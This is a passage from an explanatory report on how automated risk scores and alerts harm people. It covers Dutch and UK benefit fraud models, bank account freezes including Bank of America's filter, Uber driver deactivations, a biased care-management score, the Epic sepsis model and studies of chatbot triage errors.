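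The benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, used the model from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, before payments went out, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones for childcare and rent benefit. The highest-scoring cases went to staff. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model included self-learning elements, so this case, unlike HMRC's match, is direct evidence about machine learning. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A later analysis found that the people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

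*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) is Dienst Toeslagen's own study of what happened to the people selected. It says staff always made the decision. The model picked out almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them.

That share does not measure the model's precision, because the researchers did not judge whether each selection or correction was right, and officials could cut a benefit because a parent had not sent enough proof. In a sample of 600 childcare cases that the model had selected, staff wrote to 448 applicants for information and got no complete reply from 221. They sent a reminder to only 71 of those 221. In some of the office's procedures, staff stopped the benefit in the same letter as the reminder, although the law required them to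 wait until the deadline had passed. Of the 67 applicants in the sample who objected or asked for a revision, 46 succeeded. These cases show how a benefit could end without anyone establishing that the parent was ineligible, but the sample contained equal numbers of cases with different outcomes, so its proportions don't describe everyone the model selected.

Amnesty International and the benefits office also disagree about whether people were paid during the checks. Amnesty says that parents whom the model selected had their benefits suspended. The office says that new applicants waited for their first payment, while people who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until staff finished the check. The office's account is more detailed, but it describes the intended process. The letters that stopped payments too early show that staff did not always follow the law, so some parents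 could have had their benefits suspended as Amnesty describes.

Staff could also mark a person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to manual review. They did this more often in childcare cases selected by the model (233 of 600) than in comparison cases (186 of 600). The mark seldom led to new demands for proof.

The benefits office compared these files with others it had selected in other ways, such as for a high benefit amount, to find out how much of the harm came from the model. It found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly. Staff phoned the people in those cases somewhat more often and registered slightly fewer of them on the tax authority's list of suspected fraud. Two outside professors validated the method.

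The study's findings are narrower than its conclusion might suggest, because the office had singled out everyone in both groups as risky. They show that being selected by the model was about as bad as being selected in another way, but not how either compared with not being selected. The office also conceded that its comparison group for rent benefit had proved unsuitable.

The same model selected applications for both childcare and rent benefit. Of the selected childcare applications, 3,085 of 26,054 (about 12%) led to a label of "intent or gross negligence", compared with 612 of 66,828 (less than 1%) for rent benefit. The benefits office suggests this is because childcare debts were probably larger and, at times, any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. A parent could therefore be treated as dishonest because of the size of her debt, and the office could refuse a personal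 repayment plan to anyone with the label.

The law made such debts common, because a parent who could not account for a small part of her childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, concluded that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and that the administrative courts failed to protect people despite knowing how devastating the results were. An earlier parliamentary report found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation, according to the Associated Press. The 2024 report also found that risk-based checks violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores made the harm worse.

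The number of victims is uncertain. The government expected several thousand and has compensated 44,000 people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of those people were not victims. They had qualified because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter first, but its records indicated that it had written to many of them. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

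By the time of the office's study, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people selected by the model had been recognised as victims. They made up one in eight of the 44,000 people compensated. If NRC's sources are right that only 24,000 of those compensated were genuine victims, and all 5,500 were among them, the share is still less than one in four. Some of the 5,500 may have been harmed through a different check. The model probably determined which families in this minority were investigated, and it did so in a discriminatory way. What happened to them was so severe mainly because of rules and practices that also ruined parents the model never selected.

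### Attempts to build a fairer model

The city of Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with Smart Check, a machine-learning model that scored applications for social assistance and marked some for investigation. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The developers left out nationality, gender and postcode, and used 15 other characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit applications. They consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project.

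The model did not use nationality, but in tests on past cases it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the groups in the training data, and the gap almost disappeared. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation, and it did not reduce the number of people investigated, which had been one of Amsterdam's aims. The city dropped the model at the end of that year.

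The past cases involved people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. They may have differed from the applicants of 2023, which could explain why the correction didn't hold. Developers also have to choose what they mean by "fair", because standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose the 100,000 claims from the start of this section are split into two equal groups, with fraud in 1% of claims in the first and 3% in the second. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims, so honest people run the same risk. But its precision is 14% in the first group and 33% in the second, so an official who trusts every flag equally will be wrong more often about flagged people in the first group. The developers could make precision equal only by flagging honest claimants at different rates or catching a smaller share of the fraud in one group.

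For years, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model to choose which claims to investigate for the benefit paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed the model's selections and found that it disproportionately picked out women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and was more likely to flag them wrongly. They could test this because the agency had also investigated some claims at random, which they could use for comparison. The agency later suspended the model.

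The UK's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to flag housing benefit claims at high risk of fraud or error, which councils then reviewed. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and reported by the Guardian in 2024, about two-thirds of the claims flagged as high-risk over three years were legitimate. Councils reviewed the claims of some 200,000 people although nothing was wrong. As with child benefit, the results were worse in use than the pilot had suggested. The trial indicated that 64% of the flags would be right, but the actual share was between 34% and 37%.

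For most of these 200,000 people, the review probably meant finding documents and answering questions, which is far less harmful than a demand to repay a year's benefit. Given the flags' precision, though, the department should have designed the review on the assumption that the person was entitled to the money.

In November 2026 it emerged that the department was also testing machine learning to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, separately from the model it uses on requests for advances. Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age and often pays their rent, so a mistaken suspension would cost a household much more than a missing child benefit payment. A test like this is the best time to review a random group of claims alongside those the model selects. Without that group, the department can count wrong flags but not missed fraud, and it can't tell whether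 the model finds more problems than random selection would.

### The case for flagging

Agencies that flag claims are responding to real losses. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of what it spent on the benefit. An early check can also protect a parent who made an honest mistake. Without one, an overpayment can continue for years and leave the parent with a large debt if HMRC asks for the money back.

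Checking people at random would burden many more of them. In the example at the start, the agency would have to check 80,000 random claims to find 1,600 fraudulent ones, and the other 78,400 would be honest. The tool finds the same number with 4,900 wrong flags. HMRC made a similar argument for its use of travel data, which it thought less burdensome than asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. The comparison is valid only if the two burdens are similar. Most parents would probably prefer an occasional short form to a small chance of losing their benefit for weeks.

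Human selection is not obviously more accurate than selection by a model. HMRC's other checks on child benefit find fraud or error in about 50% of cases, and its checks on tax credits found it in about 40%. In the Netherlands, staff treated people selected for a high benefit amount much like those selected by the model. Officials can also discriminate, and their reasons may be harder to examine afterwards than a model's scores. But a model can do more damage when it makes the same error about thousands of people at once, as happened with travellers from Northern Ireland.

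The savings are substantial, but the early estimates were too high. HMRC predicted from its pilot that the travel data would save £366 million over five years and, together with some smaller checks, return £14 for every pound spent. It expected to save £128 million in the first year, but estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, from fewer enquiries than planned. Marks now expects the long-term total to be lower than the government's published estimate. HMRC hopes to make up some of the difference by looking further back in the travel records, with safeguards against the errors that the unplanned five-year period caused. None of these figures accounts for the time eligible parents spent proving their case or what they paid to borrow money while they waited.

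Even accepted in full, the savings do not justify suspending payments before claimants have replied. Families on child benefit have 1.7 children on average, so at 2026-27 rates the benefit is worth about £170 a month. If HMRC had kept paying all 23,794 claimants for one more month while it waited for replies, it would have paid about £1.6 million to people it later found ineligible. That is less than 3% of the £60 million, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. Each month of suspension would have withheld about £2.5 million from the 14,400 families who were entitled to it.

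## Frozen bank accounts and blocked platform accounts

At HMRC, a member of staff had to suspend each child benefit payment by hand. Banks and online platforms often leave that step to software, which can stop a payment or lock an account within seconds. An employee may not look at the case until hours or weeks later, and the customer cannot use the money in the meantime.

### How a fraud hold works

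A bank's software checks a payment as soon as the customer submits it. It may apply fixed rules, such as "hold any payment above £5,000 to a new recipient", or use a machine-learning model to give the payment a fraud score. The bank chooses a threshold, and the software holds any payment that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more fraud but also delays more legitimate payments.

Held payments wait in a queue for analysts, who can release a payment, question the customer or restrict the whole account. A customer's wait depends largely on how many analysts the bank employs, so a mildly suspicious payment can stay on hold as long as an obviously fraudulent one.

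Freezing an account usually does far more damage than holding one payment. Suppose a warehouse worker sells his motorbike for £600, and the buyer pays him from a hacked account. The bank links the £600 to the hacking and freezes the seller's account, which also contains £1,900 in wages. His card stops working, and his rent payment fails the next morning.

A customer whose account is frozen may find it hard to learn why. The UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for bank staff to reveal that a customer has been reported for suspected money laundering if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. US banks may not disclose such reports either. These laws don't stop a bank from telling a customer that it has restricted his account or which documents it needs. But call centre staff may not know whether a report exists, so the safest thing for them is to say very little. *Property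 completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) reports that a couple buying a house in Oxfordshire lost access to their £37,000 deposit for nearly three weeks. The digital bank Revolut called the freeze a "routine security review".

A bank rarely calls a hold a decision, because it sees the hold as time to investigate before making one. Nobody has concluded that the warehouse worker is a fraudster, and his contract probably lets the bank restrict his account. If the bank later closes the account, it will send him a letter that he can dispute. Until then he has nothing to appeal against, although his rent is already late. In the EU, he could use the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the hold is itself an automated decision. The AI Act would help him less because it has an exception for detecting financial fraud.

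### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states on prepaid cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later investigated how the bank treated cardholders who reported thefts from their cards. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) sets out its findings, which the bank neither admitted nor denied.

Until September 2020, the bank investigated such reports individually. It might compare the place of a withdrawal with the cardholder's address, look at cash machine footage or contact the cardholder. Reports surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank began putting them through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any of the three, the bank rejected the claim without investigating further and froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose the stolen money and everything left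 on the card. The bank also refused new benefit payments into frozen accounts.

Bank of America knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". For two months in the autumn, a fault stopped the freezes from taking effect. After discovering the fault, the bank froze most of the affected accounts on about 17 December.

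Getting the money back was hardest in California. The bank's rejection letters didn't mention the freeze. From December, the bank sent a second letter several days after freezing an account, but some people never received one. To regain access, cardholders generally had to prove their identity again to the state's employment department, which resolved only 1% of the calls it received in August 2020. The bank was in touch with the department almost weekly that summer but didn't tell it about the filter.

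People who rang the bank spent hours on hold, and some staff wrongly told them that the state had ordered the freeze. The bank made an exception for hardship cases that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the media. Everyone else could go weeks or months without benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

In March 2021 the bank replaced the freeze with a block, which it lifted once cardholders had proved their identity to the bank itself. The bank continued to reject claims based only on the filter's results until 8 June 2021.

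The filter wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims nationwide. The CFPB does not say how many claims the filter flagged in total, so the share of its flags that were wrong is unknown. The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 claims in California that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

### Why the CFPB didn't have to prove an automated decision

The case against Bank of America rested on two laws. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires banks to investigate reports of unauthorised payments reasonably. The Consumer Financial Protection Act prohibits unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The CFPB found that the freezes in California were unfair. It also found that taking back money already paid was "abusive", because the bank had exploited people's inability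 to protect themselves.

None of these tests depends on whether a machine made a decision. The order repeatedly states that the bank relied "solely" on its filter. Article 22 of the GDPR also uses that word, but in the order it is evidence that the bank didn't investigate. If an employee had approved each result, the bank might have had a defence under Article 22, but under the American laws the CFPB could still have asked whether that employee investigated anything and how badly the freeze hurt people.

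The duty to investigate starts when a customer reports an error, so it wouldn't help the warehouse worker, who has no unauthorised payment to report. He would have to rely on the unfairness test, under which a short hold with a quick review might well be acceptable.

The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* lists penalties of $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The bank also had to compensate cardholders, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Cardholders were to receive the money it had wrongly denied them, a lump sum for the time they lacked access to their accounts, and more if they could show greater losses. The order prohibited the bank from freezing unemployment cards solely because of an automated filter.

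### American enforcement since 2022

Regulators have since ended several such orders. The CFPB issued a similar order against U.S. Bank in 2023 over its unemployment cards, then ended it early in September 2025, after the bank had paid a $15 million penalty and made redress payments (CFPB, 2025). Banking Dive, a trade news site, describes this as one of a series of early terminations under the CFPB's head, Russell Vought. The OCC ended its own order against Bank of America in June 2026, according to *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026).

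The CFPB's order against Bank of America was due to last until at least July 2027 and appears to still be in force, since the CFPB's case page, *Bank of America, N.A*, lists no termination. The laws behind all these orders haven't changed, so a filter like Bank of America's would probably still be illegal, but banks have less reason to expect a federal regulator to act against one.

Customers can also go to court. Place (2026), in *Frozen or stolen?*, reports on Kyle Horn, a precious metals dealer in San Diego who is suing Bank of America. Horn says the bank closed his business account with about $50,000 in it and that he still couldn't access the money 18 months later. He wants his money back and protections for other customers. Even if he wins, a lawsuit on this timescale would come too late for someone who needs the money to pay this month's rent.

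### Uber drivers deactivated after fraud signals

When a platform blocks a worker's account, it cuts off future income instead of savings. Uber used software with dozens of rules to look for fraud by drivers. Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the argument was mostly about whether the decisions were "solely" automated. Uber argued that two employees on its risk team had to agree before it deactivated anyone (WageIndicator, *March 2021*), and the first court accepted this.

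The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers in April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber's internal rules required the employees to consider facts besides the software's findings. But Uber did not explain how they had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers. It concluded that Uber hadn't shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023). WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

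The remaining driver lost because Uber had undisputedly interviewed that driver before the deactivation. The court therefore found it plausible that a person had really been involved. The driver also had no right to an explanation of the software, since the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a human takes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view of the right in 2020. Metikoš is right that the limit leaves a gap, because a driver who gets an interview may still need to know what the software found to answer the accusation well.

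Uber also argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade the checks. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding all information. In the linked rulings, it required companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their approximate weight, which Metikoš thinks leaves trade secrets sufficiently protected. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

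Those rulings concerned permanent deactivation, but in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, partly for temporary blocks. The French regulator, the CNIL, had received the original complaint. According to its summary of the outcome, *Automated decisions* (2026), even a temporary deactivation on suspicion of fraud was an automated decision under Article 22, because no human took part and the driver could not earn while blocked.

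In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that Uber's systems suspended drivers who appeared to take detours to raise the fare or to accept trips they didn't intend to complete. Uber replied that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated anyone for fraud without human review. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many of them lost a day's or a week's income.

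Uber has appealed, so the finding could still change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 and, according to the authority, has stopped. It adds that the analysis would have been different under the European Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22.

A Dutch class action is testing whether Article 22 covers systems that never block anyone. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, argues that Uber's software makes automated decisions when it sets drivers' pay and assigns trips. Economists commissioned for the claimants' side have made a preliminary estimate that 48% of drivers in their Dutch data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

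### How often banks freeze the wrong account

Figures on wrongly frozen accounts are poor because most count complaints. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service received almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in the year to April 2024, up from about 2,700 the year before. It ruled for the customer in 36% of cases, according to Today in the Markets. The service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* lists 32,900 complaints about current accounts and 8,900 about electronic money in 2025/26, but doesn't separate freezes from other disputes.

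About 14% of the Channel Islands ombudsman's cases in 2025 involved frozen or closed accounts, often without a clear explanation from the bank, according to the Guernsey Press article *Banking disputes dominate Ombudsman's workload* (2026). The ombudsman received only 571 complaints in total, so that is at most about 80 cases.

The 36% covers only people who complained, and an ombudsman judges whether the bank treated the customer fairly, so the figure does not measure the error rate of fraud software. An ombudsman can side with a bank that had good grounds to check an innocent customer, or against a bank that took two months to check a guilty one. An assessor would learn much more from the bank's own records, and could ask how many holds ended with the bank finding nothing wrong, how long the slowest tenth of holds lasted, and how many frozen accounts received wages or benefits.

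### Speed, secrecy and money to live on

Banks have good reasons to freeze an account before investigating. A UK bank transfer usually arrives within seconds, and a thief can move the money on almost as quickly. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 31,300 complaints about fraud and scams in 2025, according to MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025*. In about 20,000 of them, the customer had authorised the payment after being deceived. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of such transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. Bank of America also faced real fraud in 2020. Some criminals stole from genuine cardholders, while others who had obtained benefits by fraud reported invented thefts to get refunds.

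A flag also makes it legally riskier for a bank to release a payment. Gilfix and Gicqueau warn in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that lawyers for exploited older customers in the US may use a bank's logged alerts to argue about what it knew before it released the money. Releasing a flagged payment could therefore create evidence against the bank, while wrongly holding one usually leads only to a complaint. This gives banks a reason to prefer long holds even if their software is accurate.

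The need for speed justifies an immediate hold because a hold protects money mainly in the first hours, when a thief would otherwise move it. It doesn't justify a slow review, since after those hours a longer hold helps only if someone is investigating, and the customer still has bills to pay.

Since October 2024, UK law has allowed payment providers to delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded the customer. They must normally tell the customer why. This time limit doesn't apply when a bank freezes an account because it suspects the customer, as in the warehouse worker's case.

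The American rule on reported errors puts more pressure on the bank. The bank has ten business days to investigate, and can take up to 45 days, or 90 for some types of payment, only if it provisionally credits the customer with the disputed amount. Requiring banks to release the full balance of a frozen account under a similar rule would be risky, because the criminals who faked thefts in 2020 were trying to get this kind of refund. Releasing only enough for rent and food would limit the loss.

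A bank can often do this by holding only the suspicious amount. For the warehouse worker, it could hold the £600 and release the £1,900 in wages, which would protect the hacking victim just as well. In *Dr Sajeer v Reserve Bank of India* (2023), the Kerala High Court told banks to limit each freeze to the amount in the police request. The banks had frozen the accounts after police linked incoming payments to cybercrime. UK money laundering law has also allowed banks to hold only the suspicious amount in many cases since January 2024.

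Partial access doesn't work if a thief controls the account, because the thief would get the released money. The bank would first have to check the customer's identity, as Bank of America did when it replaced freezes with blocks, or pay the customer's landlord directly. If the whole balance looks like stolen money, the bank may not be able to release any of it safely, and the customer's main protection is then a short deadline for the review.

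Secrecy should have similar limits. Publishing the exact threshold would help criminals stay below it. Asking the warehouse worker for proof of the motorbike sale, and promising an answer by Thursday, reveals much less. A money launderer asked the same question would learn which payment the bank doubted, which is a drawback, but would already know from the frozen account that something was wrong. Where the law forbids even that question, the bank can still give a date for its next review.

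## Ranking and routing patients, emergency calls and job applicants

A patient who comes 140th on a list for a programme with 100 places doesn't get a place, even though nobody has refused her. She may never learn that there was a list, whereas a customer with a frozen bank account finds out quickly because the card stops working.

Ranking mostly harms the people who are placed too low and get no attention, whereas a wrong flag brings an honest person unwanted attention. Counting false positives therefore misses much of the damage from ranking. The people placed too low are also hard to find afterwards, because a hospital that never calls a patient far down its list doesn't learn how ill she was, while an agency that investigates a flagged claim learns whether the flag was right.

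Suppose 1,000 patients want home visits from a nurse and a clinic has 100 places. Half the patients belong to group A and half to group B. The groups are equally ill, with five people from each at every point on a scale of need from 1 to 100. If the clinic ranked patients by true need, it would take everyone at 91 or above, which is 50 people from each group.

The clinic's software scores group A correctly but puts everyone in group B 10 points too low. The top 100 scores now belong to 75 people from group A, with needs of 86 or more, and 25 people from group B, with needs of 96 or more. The 25 people in group B with needs between 91 and 95 do not get places, and 25 people from group A with lower needs get them instead.

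The software still puts 950 of the 1,000 people on the correct side of the cutoff, but group B loses half its places. It ranks the people within each group in the correct order, so a nurse who compared group B patients only with one another would see nothing wrong.

With 600 places, the same error would again deprive 25 people in group B of a place, but 275 others in the group would get one, and the 25 would have needs of only 41 to 45. The error excludes needier people when places are scarcer. An assessor therefore has to ask how many places there are as well as how accurate the score is.

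### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) found an error of this kind in a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for care management. Care management gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

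The hospital's system automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and its predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care that following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. There was a reason to predict cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money.

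But cost was a poor stand-in for illness. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they had received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that they received less care partly because of obstacles such as transport and time off work, and partly because of how doctors treated Black patients and how much those patients trusted their doctors. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

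The researchers simulated a ranking without this gap to estimate who had lost places. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No model in the study came close to 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which software has to predict. The researchers also trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

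| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients' share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the group but made the forecast of spending somewhat worse. Doctors had done much less to correct the score. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black; the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

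The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. These figures describe one product a decade ago, so they are not evidence about the scores hospitals use now. They do show why an assessor should ask what outcome a score was trained to predict, and whether the records understate that outcome for some groups.

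### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. A high score sets off an alert. Doctors and nurses have limited attention, and an alert about one patient draws it away from others.

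In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were using, drawing on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred, even though it produced alerts in 6,971 (18%) of all hospitalisations. About seven in eight of the hospitalisations with alerts were false alarms.

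Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor is already treating the infection. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts to find one such patient.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That would reduce false alarms, but at least as many patients would be missed, and probably more. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but called the company's definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise.

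Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. The second uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems.

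The new version did better at every site. One measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, where 50% is no better than guessing. That chance was 63% in the 2021 test. In the new study it was 65% to 84% for the old version and 82% to 92% for the new one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's flags were correct, about twice the old version's share.

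Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins in the next 12 hours. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold.

The 60% figure excludes some patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

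The study did not measure whether the alerts save lives. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one. The 2021 results may still be more relevant for patients in hospitals with the old version.

### AI triage in emergency departments, emergency calls and chatbots

The EU AI Act lists the triage of emergency calls and patients as high-risk, whether or not the software makes the final decision. The main danger is under-triage, or treating a case as less urgent than it is.

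AI triage in emergency departments is best compared with triage by nurses, who do the job now. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared nurses and two chatbots with physicians' ratings of about 1,500 patients. Nurses agreed with the physicians in 53.1% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that software could improve on current triage, or make it worse if a hospital chose the wrong product. Agreement with physicians also doesn't show that children would be treated sooner. Much of the earlier evidence is even more limited. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a 2026 review, includes tests of ChatGPT on only 30 and 50 cases.

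The most useful evidence on emergency calls is a randomised trial in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019, in which software monitored calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93% of cardiac arrests when they saw the alerts and 91% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. About one alert in eight was correct. Speech recognition and language models have improved greatly since then, so a current system might do better, but the trial gives reason not to assume that an accurate alert changes what a dispatcher does.

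When a person at home describes her symptoms to a consumer chatbot, she decides from its answer whether to go to hospital, without a nurse or dispatcher involved. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for health questions like these in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

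Researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Only four of the cases were clear emergencies, and all involved either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 33 of the 64 responses to these four cases, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead, and 28 of those 33 responses concerned asthma. In a separate test of strokes and other textbook emergencies, it never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

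*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other AI models on the original cases. On the same four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they asked for a single letter in reply to the same reworded message.

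All the free-text "misses" fell into the category for care within 24 to 48 hours. The typical answer told the patient to be seen that day and, in the diabetic case without laboratory results, to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone test was high. The four-level scale had no level for this advice. The physician who audited the answers also doubted that the asthma case had to be classed as an emergency.

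The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot will miss an emergency. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't have access to ChatGPT Health, so their critique can't rule out that it misses emergencies. The critique also doesn't explain another of the original results. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when a patient with suicidal thoughts described only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which made him no safer.

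Newer models still make such errors, though less often. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 comparison on respiratory questions, reports under-triage rates from 4.7% of answers for ChatGPT-5.5 to 13.3% for Grok 4.1. In the high-risk cases, the rates were 8% and 22%. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged an emergency. The chatbot rated its confidence as high in all 23, so users can't rely on a chatbot to signal doubt when it makes this error.

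These tests compare chatbots with a reference answer rather than with what people would otherwise do, such as searching the web or waiting until morning, so they can't show whether chatbots delay more care than they prompt.

### nH Predict and care after hospital

Patients can also lose care because of an estimate. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need a nursing home or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The tool compares them with earlier patients. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted date, the patient has to go home, pay for further care or appeal.

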